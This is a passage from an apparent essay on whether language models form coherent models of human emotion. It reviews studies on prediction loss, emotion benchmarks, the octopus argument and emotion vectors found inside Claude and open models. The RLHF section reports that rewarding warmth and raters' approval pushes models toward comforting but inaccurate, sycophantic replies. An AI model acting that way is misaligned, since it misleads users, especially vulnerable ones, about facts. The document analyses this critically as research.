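However, which solution a network learns depends on more than the loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) confirms that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. But it also reports that standard training tended towards the solutions that transferred better, and that larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss. So even if the loss cannot distinguish the table from the causal model, the training procedure might favour the causal model.

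### How far conventional associations go

The table does well because most stories are of the common kinds. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how far this holds for real writing. The researchers collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotions. They hid the emotion words, which covered 251 emotions, and asked 14 language models to fill them in. To give credit for near misses, they also described each word by ten yes-or-no features, eight for basic emotions and two for positive and negative sentiment, and checked whether the model's word matched the original on all ten.

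GPT-4o found the exact word 31.3% of the time and matched all ten features 38.8% of the time. RoBERTa, with only 125 million parameters, scored 31.8% and 36.9%. RoBERTa had an advantage because it was originally trained to fill in blanks. Still, a network that small probably has no elaborate theory of emotion, so recovering the author's word as often as GPT-4o did evidently does not require one. Some posts nearly reveal the answer. In one published example, somebody without acting experience has won a film role, the hidden word is "afraid", and the author later writes that they are "scared".

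The scores were low, and the errors had a pattern. The best models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful" where people wrote "scared", "tired" or "happy". They also toned emotions down, writing "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". Showing GPT-4o four similar posts with their answers raised its exact matches to 36.4%. Telling the models to think step by step made most of them worse and barely changed GPT-4o's results.

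Shu and colleagues then ran a check that weakens this as evidence that the models misread people. They took 213 posts on which GPT-4o and the post's author disagreed even at the level of the ten features, and asked three emotion experts which word fitted better, without telling them whose was whose. By majority vote, the experts chose the model's word in 97 cases and the author's in 89, judged both equally good in 5, and reached no majority in 22. Agreement among the experts was only fair (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The text often does not determine a single emotion word, so a model can miss the author's word without misunderstanding the situation. The study is therefore better evidence that word-filling is a poor test of structure than that models lack structure.

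### What a single label leaves out

Fine-tuning on emotion labels does not fix this, because both predictors in the exam example assign the same label to the typical student who did not study. A label chosen from fifteen emotions also carries at most $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits, while sixteen appraisal ratings on eleven-point scales, the format that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, could carry up to 55. Real ratings are correlated and carry much less, but the label "guilt" still does not specify whether the person found the situation certain, effortful or unfair.

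Training on labels that omit appraisals does not necessarily remove appraisals from the pretrained model. In Dalla Riva's framework, adding a new task to the training mix can create new distinctions but cannot make an old one useless, as long as some of the original text stays in the mix. This guarantee does not cover training on labels alone. The argument therefore shows that labels are a weak source of structure, but not whether they damage structure from pretraining.

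### Why approval is a poor teacher of emotion

RLHF could in principle do better, since raters see a whole reply and not one word. The trouble is what they approve of. Take the guilty student who writes to a chatbot about her exam, and suppose that 70% of raters prefer the comforting but inaccurate reply to the one that accepts her regret. The reward model then learns a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ for the comforting reply. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective weights each reply by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$, so the odds of the comforting reply rise by a factor of

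$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into a model that almost always gives the reply they prefer. If the model initially produced the two replies equally often, it would give the comforting one 84% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), independent raters found models' replies more empathic than human-written ones. Human replies had an average empathy score of 3.71, while those from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 scored between 4.14 and 4.20. These scores measure how empathic a reply seems to a reader, not whether it is right about why the person is upset.

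In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer answers, and the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The problem was worse when users expressed vulnerability. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the instructions for making the answers warmer included "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings and keeping every factual detail the same, so the researchers had not asked for the errors. But the training used rewritten answers, not raters' preferences, and the errors were mostly about facts. The study makes it plausible that rewarding warmth would also make models worse at judging emotions, but it did not test that.

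Raters' judgements are also unreliable in more ordinary ways. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several human biases that could affect them, including a tendency to endorse answers that fit one's own beliefs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two RLHF datasets that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' opinions are probably no firmer when they have to guess how a stranger appraised an event.

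Approval is still a useful signal. Raters will mark down a reply that congratulates the student on failing, and a model that never worked out what had upset people would make many such mistakes. But if both replies read well, approval cannot distinguish a model that understands the student's appraisal from one that has learned a safe, kind reply for students who fail exams.

### The octopus argument

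An older argument holds that text cannot teach meaning at all, which, if correct, would make the sceptic's case much stronger. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns, from the messages alone, to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when the remaining islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

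Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots would give sensible advice, so the example is dated. But the argument was about what text can teach in principle, and better answers alone do not refute it.

Piantadosi and Hill gave the main reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They point out that many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no object you can point to. They argue that a concept gets most of its meaning from its role among other concepts. For example, a postage stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered, even if it is made of glass. Text carries clues to these roles because people used the concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill say it is an empirical question whether predicting text is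 enough to recover the roles, and they think the early evidence suggests that it partly is.

This reply suits emotion particularly well. Guilt is more like an abstract concept such as justice than a physical object such as a coconut. Much of its role consists of the links that appraisal theory describes, in which seeing a failure as one's own doing leads to feeling bad and wanting to apologise. The octopus would not feel guilt and would never have seen a guilty face, but it could have read about those links many times.

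Even if the octopus argument is sound, it does not show that a language model lacks a coherent world model of emotion. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) explains that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows if meaning requires a connection to something outside language. Under that definition, a system could have a rich, structured internal model of the world and still have no access to meaning, because it built the model from text. The argument also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on data that spell out how pieces of text relate in meaning, and some of the fine-tuning that chatbots receive may use such data.

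### Four stories about anxiety, despair, irritation and rage

If models rely on associations, they should do worst where several emotions share a tone and differ only in their appraisals. Hota and colleagues tested roughly this with 11 short stories. Seven were written to evoke a basic emotion such as joy, fear or shame, and four to evoke anxiety, despair, irritation or rage. The human answers came from an earlier study of 106 people. The models answered ten times per story, either rating how strong each emotion was or choosing one emotion from a list. The figures below are $R^2$ values, the share of variation explained by a straight-line fit between the models' answers and the human ones.

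| Model | Basic emotions, strength | Basic emotions, choice | Four negative emotions, strength | Four negative emotions, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.00 |

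Hota and colleagues conclude that the models capture broad emotional tone but lack the appraisal reasoning needed to separate similar negative emotions. The results fit that conclusion, most strikingly for GPT-4o. Its ratings of the four negative emotions agreed fairly well with people's, but its choices among the same emotions did not agree at all. A model with one coherent account of the stories should not depend so much on the question format. However, Gemma 3 had the same problem with the basic emotions, so the format may explain part of the failure.

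Four stories are also too few for these numbers to mean much. Suppose that 70% of people choose the intended emotion for each story and 10% choose each of the others, and that a model gives the same answer all ten times. If $R^2$ is the squared correlation across the sixteen shares, a model that agrees with the majority on $k$ of the four stories scores $((k-1)/3)^2$. That is 0.00 for one story, 0.11 for two, 0.44 for three and 1.00 for all four. The gap between GPT-4o's 0.00 and Phi-4's 0.55 could therefore result from different answers on just two or three stories.

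The low agreement on the strength of negative emotions is also hard to interpret, because the ratings seem to have varied little. The typical error was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for the basic emotions. Smaller errors together with a lower $R^2$ suggest that there was little variation to explain.

The study also did not compare models with and without an explicit theory of emotion, so it cannot show that lacking one caused the failures. All six models are well behind current ones. The study is a reasonable illustration of what the sceptic expects to find, but weak evidence that today's models have the problem.

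The sceptical argument shows that low loss, correct labels and satisfied raters do not guarantee a coherent world model of emotion, but it does not show that models lack one. Its opponents reply that a character's unstated appraisals affect so much of what she says and does next that a good enough predictor has to track them. Which side is right depends on how often ordinary text contains cases like the student with the wrong syllabus and on what models learn from them, and neither can be determined from the loss function.

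## The case that predicting human text already requires a model of emotion

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and what they wrote depended partly on how they felt. The sceptic's opponents argue that if a model can't predict people's words very well without working out their emotions, then pretraining rewards it for doing so. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this argument informally in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, saying that to predict text well you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People act as they do because of their thoughts and feelings, so a good enough predictor could deduce those too.

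### Averaging over hidden emotions

Let $x$ be the text so far, $e$ the emotional state of the person it describes, and $y$ what comes next. By the rules of probability, the best prediction is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e).$$

A predictor should estimate what would follow from each emotion the person might have, and weight those estimates by how likely each emotion is given the text.

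This equation holds for any hidden variable, so it does not prove that a network computes the right-hand side. But no table could list every text, and a few emotional states summarise many of them.

How much a model gains by tracking the emotion depends on how much this lowers its loss. Suppose that in half of all stories about a failed exam, the text makes guilt 90% likely, and in the other half 10% likely. Guilty students apologise to someone in the next sentence 30% of the time, and other students 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of an apology is then 0.275 in the first half of the stories and 0.075 in the second. A model that ignores the evidence about guilt has to predict 0.175 every time, which raises its average loss by

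$$H(0.175) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(0.275) + H(0.075)\big] \approx 0.4637 - 0.4273 \approx 0.036,$$

where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. That is roughly 150 times the 0.00025 that separated the causal model from the table of associations. The argument therefore works much better for the broad question of whether a student feels guilty than for rare cases like the student who skipped studying for an exam she would have failed anyway.

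Suppose the model already uses cues $C$, and the rest of the text helps predict the next words $Y$ only through the emotion $E$. The gain from tracking the emotion is then at most $I(Y; E \mid C)$, the mutual information between the emotion and the next words given those cues. In the example, where the model starts with no cues, this limit is about 0.059.

Prediction can teach a model nothing about an emotion that leaves no trace in the text. If a guilty student writes exactly what a sad one would, for example, the model cannot learn to tell them apart. Some appraisals leave almost no trace, such as how certain the writer felt. Hofmann and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly on this.

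The ceiling is also zero if a simpler cue predicts the text just as well as the emotion does. When a story includes the sentence "I feel awful about letting Mum down", that sentence may predict an apology as well as the character's guilt does. If so, a model that has learned this cue predicts the apology no better by also representing guilt.

Fiction complicates this further because characters have only the emotions their author imagined. A model can learn from novels only the theory of emotion that writers share, which may differ from how emotions work. This difference matters little if the aim is to match people's everyday theory, but more if it is to predict what real students feel.

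### Whose emotions does the model track?

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a similar argument about beliefs and goals. In Andreas's account, a writer's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces the text. A model receives only the text, but predicting it well requires inferring something about the writer. Andreas notes that this account is simplified, since real writing also depends on other mental states, such as emotion.

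Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's internal state to its average for the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that kind of author's beliefs.

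Many of the encyclopedia's articles are coherent even though the whole is not, and the network learned to continue each article in a way that fit it. The same could happen with emotion. Averaging Ann's and Ben's views of failing students gave inconsistent answers, but a model that first infers which of them is writing can be consistent in each case. A model might therefore have several coherent theories of emotion, one for each kind of writer, and contradict itself across conversations because it used different theories in them.

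Andreas also explains that this kind of learning can fail because hidden variables are hard to discover without labels. Researchers who tried to learn grammar this way often ended up with the wrong structure, but even tens of annotated examples improved their results dramatically. He therefore suggests that a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help language models too.

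### Networks that track a known hidden state

Emotions change over the course of a story, so a predictor also has to update its beliefs about them. If $\eta$ is a row of probabilities for the possible hidden states, the correct update after reading token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ produces the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the new values, and dividing by that total makes them sum to one. In the exam story, $\eta$ might start with most of its weight on fear and shift towards guilt or sadness once the student gets her results.

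Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn this update in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from artificial processes with known hidden states, and found that a linear map could recover the correct probabilities of those states from the activations. In one process, many different beliefs about the hidden state give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$), but not distances between the next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). A language model might likewise represent guilt and sadness differently, even where both predict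 that a character will cry and differ only in what they predict afterward.

In those experiments the hidden process generated the whole language, whereas emotion is one influence on text among many. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports a more realistic test. A language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, switching about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million parameters on the text alone. A linear readout of its activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole process and 12.5% for random guessing. The variable provided only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token (the nat is the unit of the losses above), so a network can learn to track a variable that influences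 text only weakly. But this variable affected every token after the opening words, while guilt may affect only a few sentences of a story.

Large pretrained models also seem to track hidden states that first appear in a prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that a linear readout can recover a model's beliefs about an unfamiliar artificial process, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tracks how such beliefs change when the distribution behind a list of numbers changes partway through. None of these hidden states is an emotion, so the experiments support the general mechanism but not its application to guilt or sadness.

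### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a neuron that tracked sentiment, which is close to an emotion. They had spent about a month training the network on 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time, without ever showing it the star ratings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later used this neuron as their main example of a world model.

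A threshold on this neuron, the sentiment unit, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.9%, so this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. When the researchers fixed the unit at its negative value, some of the negative reviews the network generated still included a kind sentence, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

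Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why the network represented sentiment so cleanly. They suggest that sentiment is very useful for predicting a review. This is the simplest form of the argument from hidden states. A reviewer's opinion affects nearly every sentence, so a network that tracks it lowers its loss slightly on each one. Distinguishing guilt from sadness would help less, because the difference affects far less text.

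What the network learned also depended on its training text. Its accuracy soon levelled off on reviews of businesses, where hospitality and atmosphere matter, and the researchers warn that a network trained on novels would probably not preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. Modern models are trained on a much wider range of text, and researchers have since found internal directions for specific emotions in them. The 2017 result still matters because the network was trained only to predict the next byte, so no later training could explain it.

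### Amy's college applications

In Gandhi and colleagues' causal template, an outcome and two appraisals cause an emotion, which may then cause a facial expression. They illustrate it with Amy, a high-school student who has applied to a local state college and a private liberal arts college. One accepts her and the other rejects her. How she feels depends on which one she wanted and on whether she thought she could influence the decision.

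A language model filled in the template with a background story, two possible outcomes and two versions of each of two appraisals, which combine into eight scenarios. Each scenario gives four questions, which hide the outcome, one of the two appraisals or the emotion. That makes 32 questions per story, and adding a picture of the person's face makes 32 more. Ten stories vary whether the outcome fits the person's goals and whether she feels in control of it. Another ten vary how safe and how expected the outcome is. The 20 stories make up the 1,280 questions, and about 20 participants answered each question.

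The design rules out the simplest associations. In every version, Amy is accepted by one college and rejected by the other, and each outcome appears equally often with each goal. The word "rejected" therefore doesn't predict whether she is happy, and a model has to combine the outcome with what she wanted to infer how she feels.

Gandhi and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figures below are the percentage of answers that matched the majority of participants on questions without faces. Random guessing would score 25% for emotions and 50% for everything else.

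| Hidden element | Appraisals in the story | People | Example of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Goals and control | 64.0 | Claude, 62.3 |
| Outcome | Goals and control | 91.7 | GPT-4, 80.9 |
| Outcome | Safety and expectedness | 76.1 | GPT-4, 90.4 |
| Fit with goals | Goals and control | 86.1 | GPT-4, 88.6 |
| Control | Goals and control | 72.8 | Claude, 86.8 |
| Safety | Safety and expectedness | 70.3 | Claude, 60.9 |

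These are good scores, and they cover inferences in several directions. A system that could only infer emotions from events would fail the questions about outcomes and appraisals.

Claude's emotion score of 62% is only about 12 points better than a model could get by judging pleasantness alone. In Amy's story the options are joyful, grateful, frustrated and disappointed. A model that worked out only whether she got what she wanted, and then guessed between the two pleasant or the two unpleasant emotions, would match the majority about half the time, as long as most people chose an emotion that fitted the outcome. Claude's 87% on the control question is stronger evidence that it can use an appraisal other than pleasantness, because control distinguishes frustration from disappointment in the template.

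Agreement with the majority is also a limited standard. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100%, so a score near the human one means the model agrees with the majority about as often as a randomly chosen participant does. A system that had learned the average of many people's opinions should often beat individuals, whose views vary, without understanding emotion any better than they do. Gandhi and colleagues partly address this by sampling 20 answers from each model and comparing their spread with that of human answers. The models' spread was closer to the human one than an even spread across the options was, but that baseline is easy to beat.

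Another worry is that other models might find the scenarios unusually easy because a language model wrote them. The test isn't circular, because the model that wrote them did not have to decide what anyone would feel, and the standard of correctness came from people. But the scenarios state appraisals that ordinary writing leaves unsaid, such as Amy's belief that she can influence the admissions process. They therefore test whether a model can combine appraisals it has been given, which is easier than inferring them from an untidy story. The 1,280 questions are also based on only 20 stories, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

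Asking the models to reason step by step raised agreement by 6.9 percentage points on average, and from 71% to 89% for GPT-4's judgements about goals. Shu and colleagues found that it made most models worse at restoring a missing emotion word. This is likely because Amy's story contains the facts needed to work out the answer, while several words may fit a Reddit post. The gain in agreement suggests that the models could use more of the causal structure when they wrote out intermediate steps than when they answered at once, but it does not show that the written steps produced the answer.

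Pictures of faces raised agreement on emotions by 8.9 points on average, but models did not always combine the clues well. In the stories about goals and control, adding a face lowered Claude's agreement on outcomes from 87% to 73%.

### Familiar stories and unfamiliar rules

The scenarios were new, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but stories about college applications are common in training data. An earlier, much smaller test included a less familiar setting. Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella (2023), in *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, asked GPT-4 which team a spectator supported, given what had happened in a match and how he felt. GPT-4 answered all 22 questions about football correctly but got eight of 30 wrong about Quidditch, the Harry Potter sport in which catching a golden ball earns 150 points and ends the match.

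Four of the errors concerned a team that was 160 points behind when it caught the ball, and so lost. GPT-4 seems to have treated the catch as good for the team, as it usually is. When the researchers asked how many points the catch was worth and told GPT-4 to use that information, it corrected all its answers. So it had learned the rule but had not applied it, as one would expect if it relied on a superficial cue until prompted to use the facts.

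GPT-4 also answered the same question differently depending on whether it was asked alone or with similar ones. When asked only which team a "mad" spectator supported, it replied that it could not tell, but it answered correctly when the question was part of a group. It therefore failed the requirement that answers agree across question formats, though the model is now more than three years old.

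### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists have tests of how well people understand emotions, with answers marked right or wrong. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models took five of these tests, ten times each. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

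| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | The emotion a situation causes, or the cause of an emotion | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | What they would think in a stressful situation at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | What they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 75% | 45% |

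The last two tests exaggerate the gap. People taking them report what they would think or do, so someone who knows that self-blame is unhelpful may still admit to it. A chatbot has no such habits to report and can choose the best option. The first two rows compare understanding of emotion more fairly, and the models lead by 18 points in both.

The STEU is especially relevant because its correct answers come from appraisal theory, but an item can follow the theory and still be easy to answer by association. In an example from *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's own summary of the work, Alex suddenly feels fear while walking home. The options are that he forgot his office keys, heard laughter, saw a barking dog behind a fence, or heard footsteps in a dark alley. Footsteps in a dark alley are a familiar cause of fear in thrillers, so a reader can pick that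 answer without a theory of fear.

The models may also have seen the questions before. The STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items are available online, and the first two tests date from 2008. The models did best on the GECo Regulation test, whose items are under copyright. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because copyrighted text can still end up in training data, and because a system trained to give sensible advice can easily tell acceptance from catastrophising.

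Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. Raters judged only 12% of the new scenarios highly similar to an original. Across 467 participants, the new and original tests were equally difficult on average, but the results for individual tests varied widely. People scored 93% on the new STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. A low score could mean that the new questions were hard or that ChatGPT-4's answers were debatable. Writing a usable test still takes more than recalling an old one, although ChatGPT-4 had just worked through the originals and been corrected on its mistakes.

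All the models in these studies are about two years old or more. Even the February 2026 revision of Gandhi and colleagues' paper only has results for models from 2023 and 2024. Current models would probably score higher on both sets of questions, but the problems with published items, explicit appraisals and majority answers would remain.

### Concepts in models trained only to predict text

A more basic problem is that every model in the two studies had gone through post-training. Because their scores reflect the whole training process, they count against the claim that standard training is inadequate, but they don't show that predicting text alone is enough. Gandhi and colleagues list the roles of pretraining and post-training among their open questions.

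Research on concepts other than emotion provides some of the missing evidence. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested only base models, which have had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They showed each model example descriptions, each paired with the word it defines, and then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". LLaMA 3 70B produced the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

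The pattern of similarities among the model's internal representations of the described concepts barely changed when the examples changed. With 24 examples, it correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from 120. The model's similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of concepts, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed representation. The representations also predicted people's ratings of things on particular scales, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

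These results support Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that predicting text can recover much of a concept's role among other concepts, but they also show the limits of text. The model agreed with people's choice of the odd one out of three objects 52% of the time. The maximum possible was 68%, because people's own choices were not fully consistent. The model did worst when people relied on colour or texture, which writers have little reason to describe in detail. This may be less of a problem for emotion, because appraisals such as blame are easier to put into words than an exact shade of yellow, but Xu and colleagues tested mainly concrete objects.

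They also caution that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. And similarity is a weaker structure than a causal theory. A model could place guilt near shame and far from joy, as people do, without predicting that a student who spent the two weeks before her exam in hospital will probably feel less guilt.

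## Emotion representations found inside models

Different internal processes can produce the same answers on a test, so some researchers have looked for representations of emotion inside the models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one emotion concept, such as guilt. If a model has a causal account of emotion, its activations along these directions should depend on a person's situation and not only on the words that describe it. Changing those activations should also change the model's answers as the account predicts.

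In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time.

### How to extract an emotion vector

The method starts from a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". Claude wrote twelve short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student who learns that her scholarship application was denied, for a total of 205,200 stories. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a story about guilt had to convey it through what the character did, said and thought.

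The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion may not be apparent yet, and averaged the rest. Let $\bar h_e$ be the average over all 1,200 stories about emotion $e$. Subtracting the average for all 171 emotions gives a raw vector:

$$u_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}.$$

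This cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Activations also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. To remove some of that variation, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ (each of length one) in which those activations varied, taking enough of them to cover half of the variation. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector:

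$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k.$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers. If the guilt stories averaged (5, 4) and all the stories together averaged (3, 3), the raw guilt vector would be (2, 1). If neutral text varied only in the second number, the last step would set that number to zero, leaving (2, 0). Researchers can then measure guilt in a new text by checking how far its activations point in that direction.

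This procedure produces a vector for every word on the list, even if the model doesn't use it, so the evidence for emotion representations has to come from how the vectors activate on other text and what happens when researchers alter them.

### Implied emotions and a dose of painkiller

Sofroniew and colleagues first wrote twelve messages to Claude that each implied an emotion without naming it. In one, meant to imply guilt, the user forgot his mother's birthday, and she found out that he had been at a party instead of calling her. The messages generally activated the vectors for their intended emotions.

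The researchers took these readings at the colon just before Claude's reply, where the vectors also reflect the tone of that reply. In another experiment, readings at that colon correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The influence of the reply's tone probably explains why all twelve messages activated the "loving" vector.

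A second test changed only the dose in a user's message. The user says they feel great because they have just taken some Tylenol and all their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The model must therefore have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

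This is much closer to appraisal than spotting sad words is. But the user is cheerful in both versions, so "terrified" describes how someone who knew the safe dose would evaluate the situation, not how the user feels. A model that predicts the user's feelings has to distinguish the two, and the Tylenol test doesn't show whether Claude does.

### How the vectors are arranged

Vectors for similar emotions pointed in similar directions, with fear near anxiety and sadness near grief. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings ($r = 0.81$), and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings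 ($r = 0.66$).

These two scales place the guilty student and the sad student close together, as they do in psychology. The remaining 59% of the variation might include agency or certainty, but the comparison with human ratings covered only valence and arousal.

### The missing persistent state

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent representation of any character's emotional state, including the assistant's, whereas a person who receives terrible news stays sad even while reading a cheerful sentence.

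To look for an emotion representation inside a model, researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, its responses were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

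The model can still recover a character's emotion later in a text. In sixteen short texts, two people had different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. Claude also represented the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion in nearly perpendicular directions. It used the same directions when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two people with generic names.

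A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it has less need than a brain to keep a state active. In a coherent world model of emotion, a student who felt guilty in the first chapter of a novel should still apologise in the third, and looking back at her guilt at that point may be enough. The researchers add that a persistent state could exist in a form their linear methods would miss. The failure to find one is therefore weak evidence against coherence, though texts of a few sentences don't show that looking back works over a whole novel.

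### The same arrangement in other models

The arrangement found in Claude also appears in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction on both, with nine stories per emotion. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. These are the highest values across all layers and two sets of stories, so they make the match look somewhat stronger than it is.

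The correlation for arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. With stories by Gemma, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma, but with stories by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Since both models showed higher correlations with Gemma's stories, the difference probably comes from the stories, not from how the models represent arousal.

The two models also differed in where valence appeared. In Apertus it was absent from the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma it peaked early and, with one set of stories, had almost vanished from the first component two layers later. The overall arrangement of Gemma's vectors barely changed at that point, so valence was probably still represented but no longer dominant. A single correlation from one layer can therefore be misleading.

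Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran a larger replication on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which had only been through pretraining. Hollowell had Claude write another 205,200 stories and used them to extract vectors from the model. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The arousal correlation matches Claude's, but it held only in the later layers and with the full list of 171 emotions, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. Human feedback cannot have created this structure, because the base model has had no assistant training. Anthropic also found broadly similar activations in Claude's own base model.

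All of these vectors come from fiction written by language models, which may be more stereotyped than what people write. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that human raters labelled with emotions. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose the emotion in each comment from a list, and recorded the models' activations. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that were hard to distinguish counted as close.

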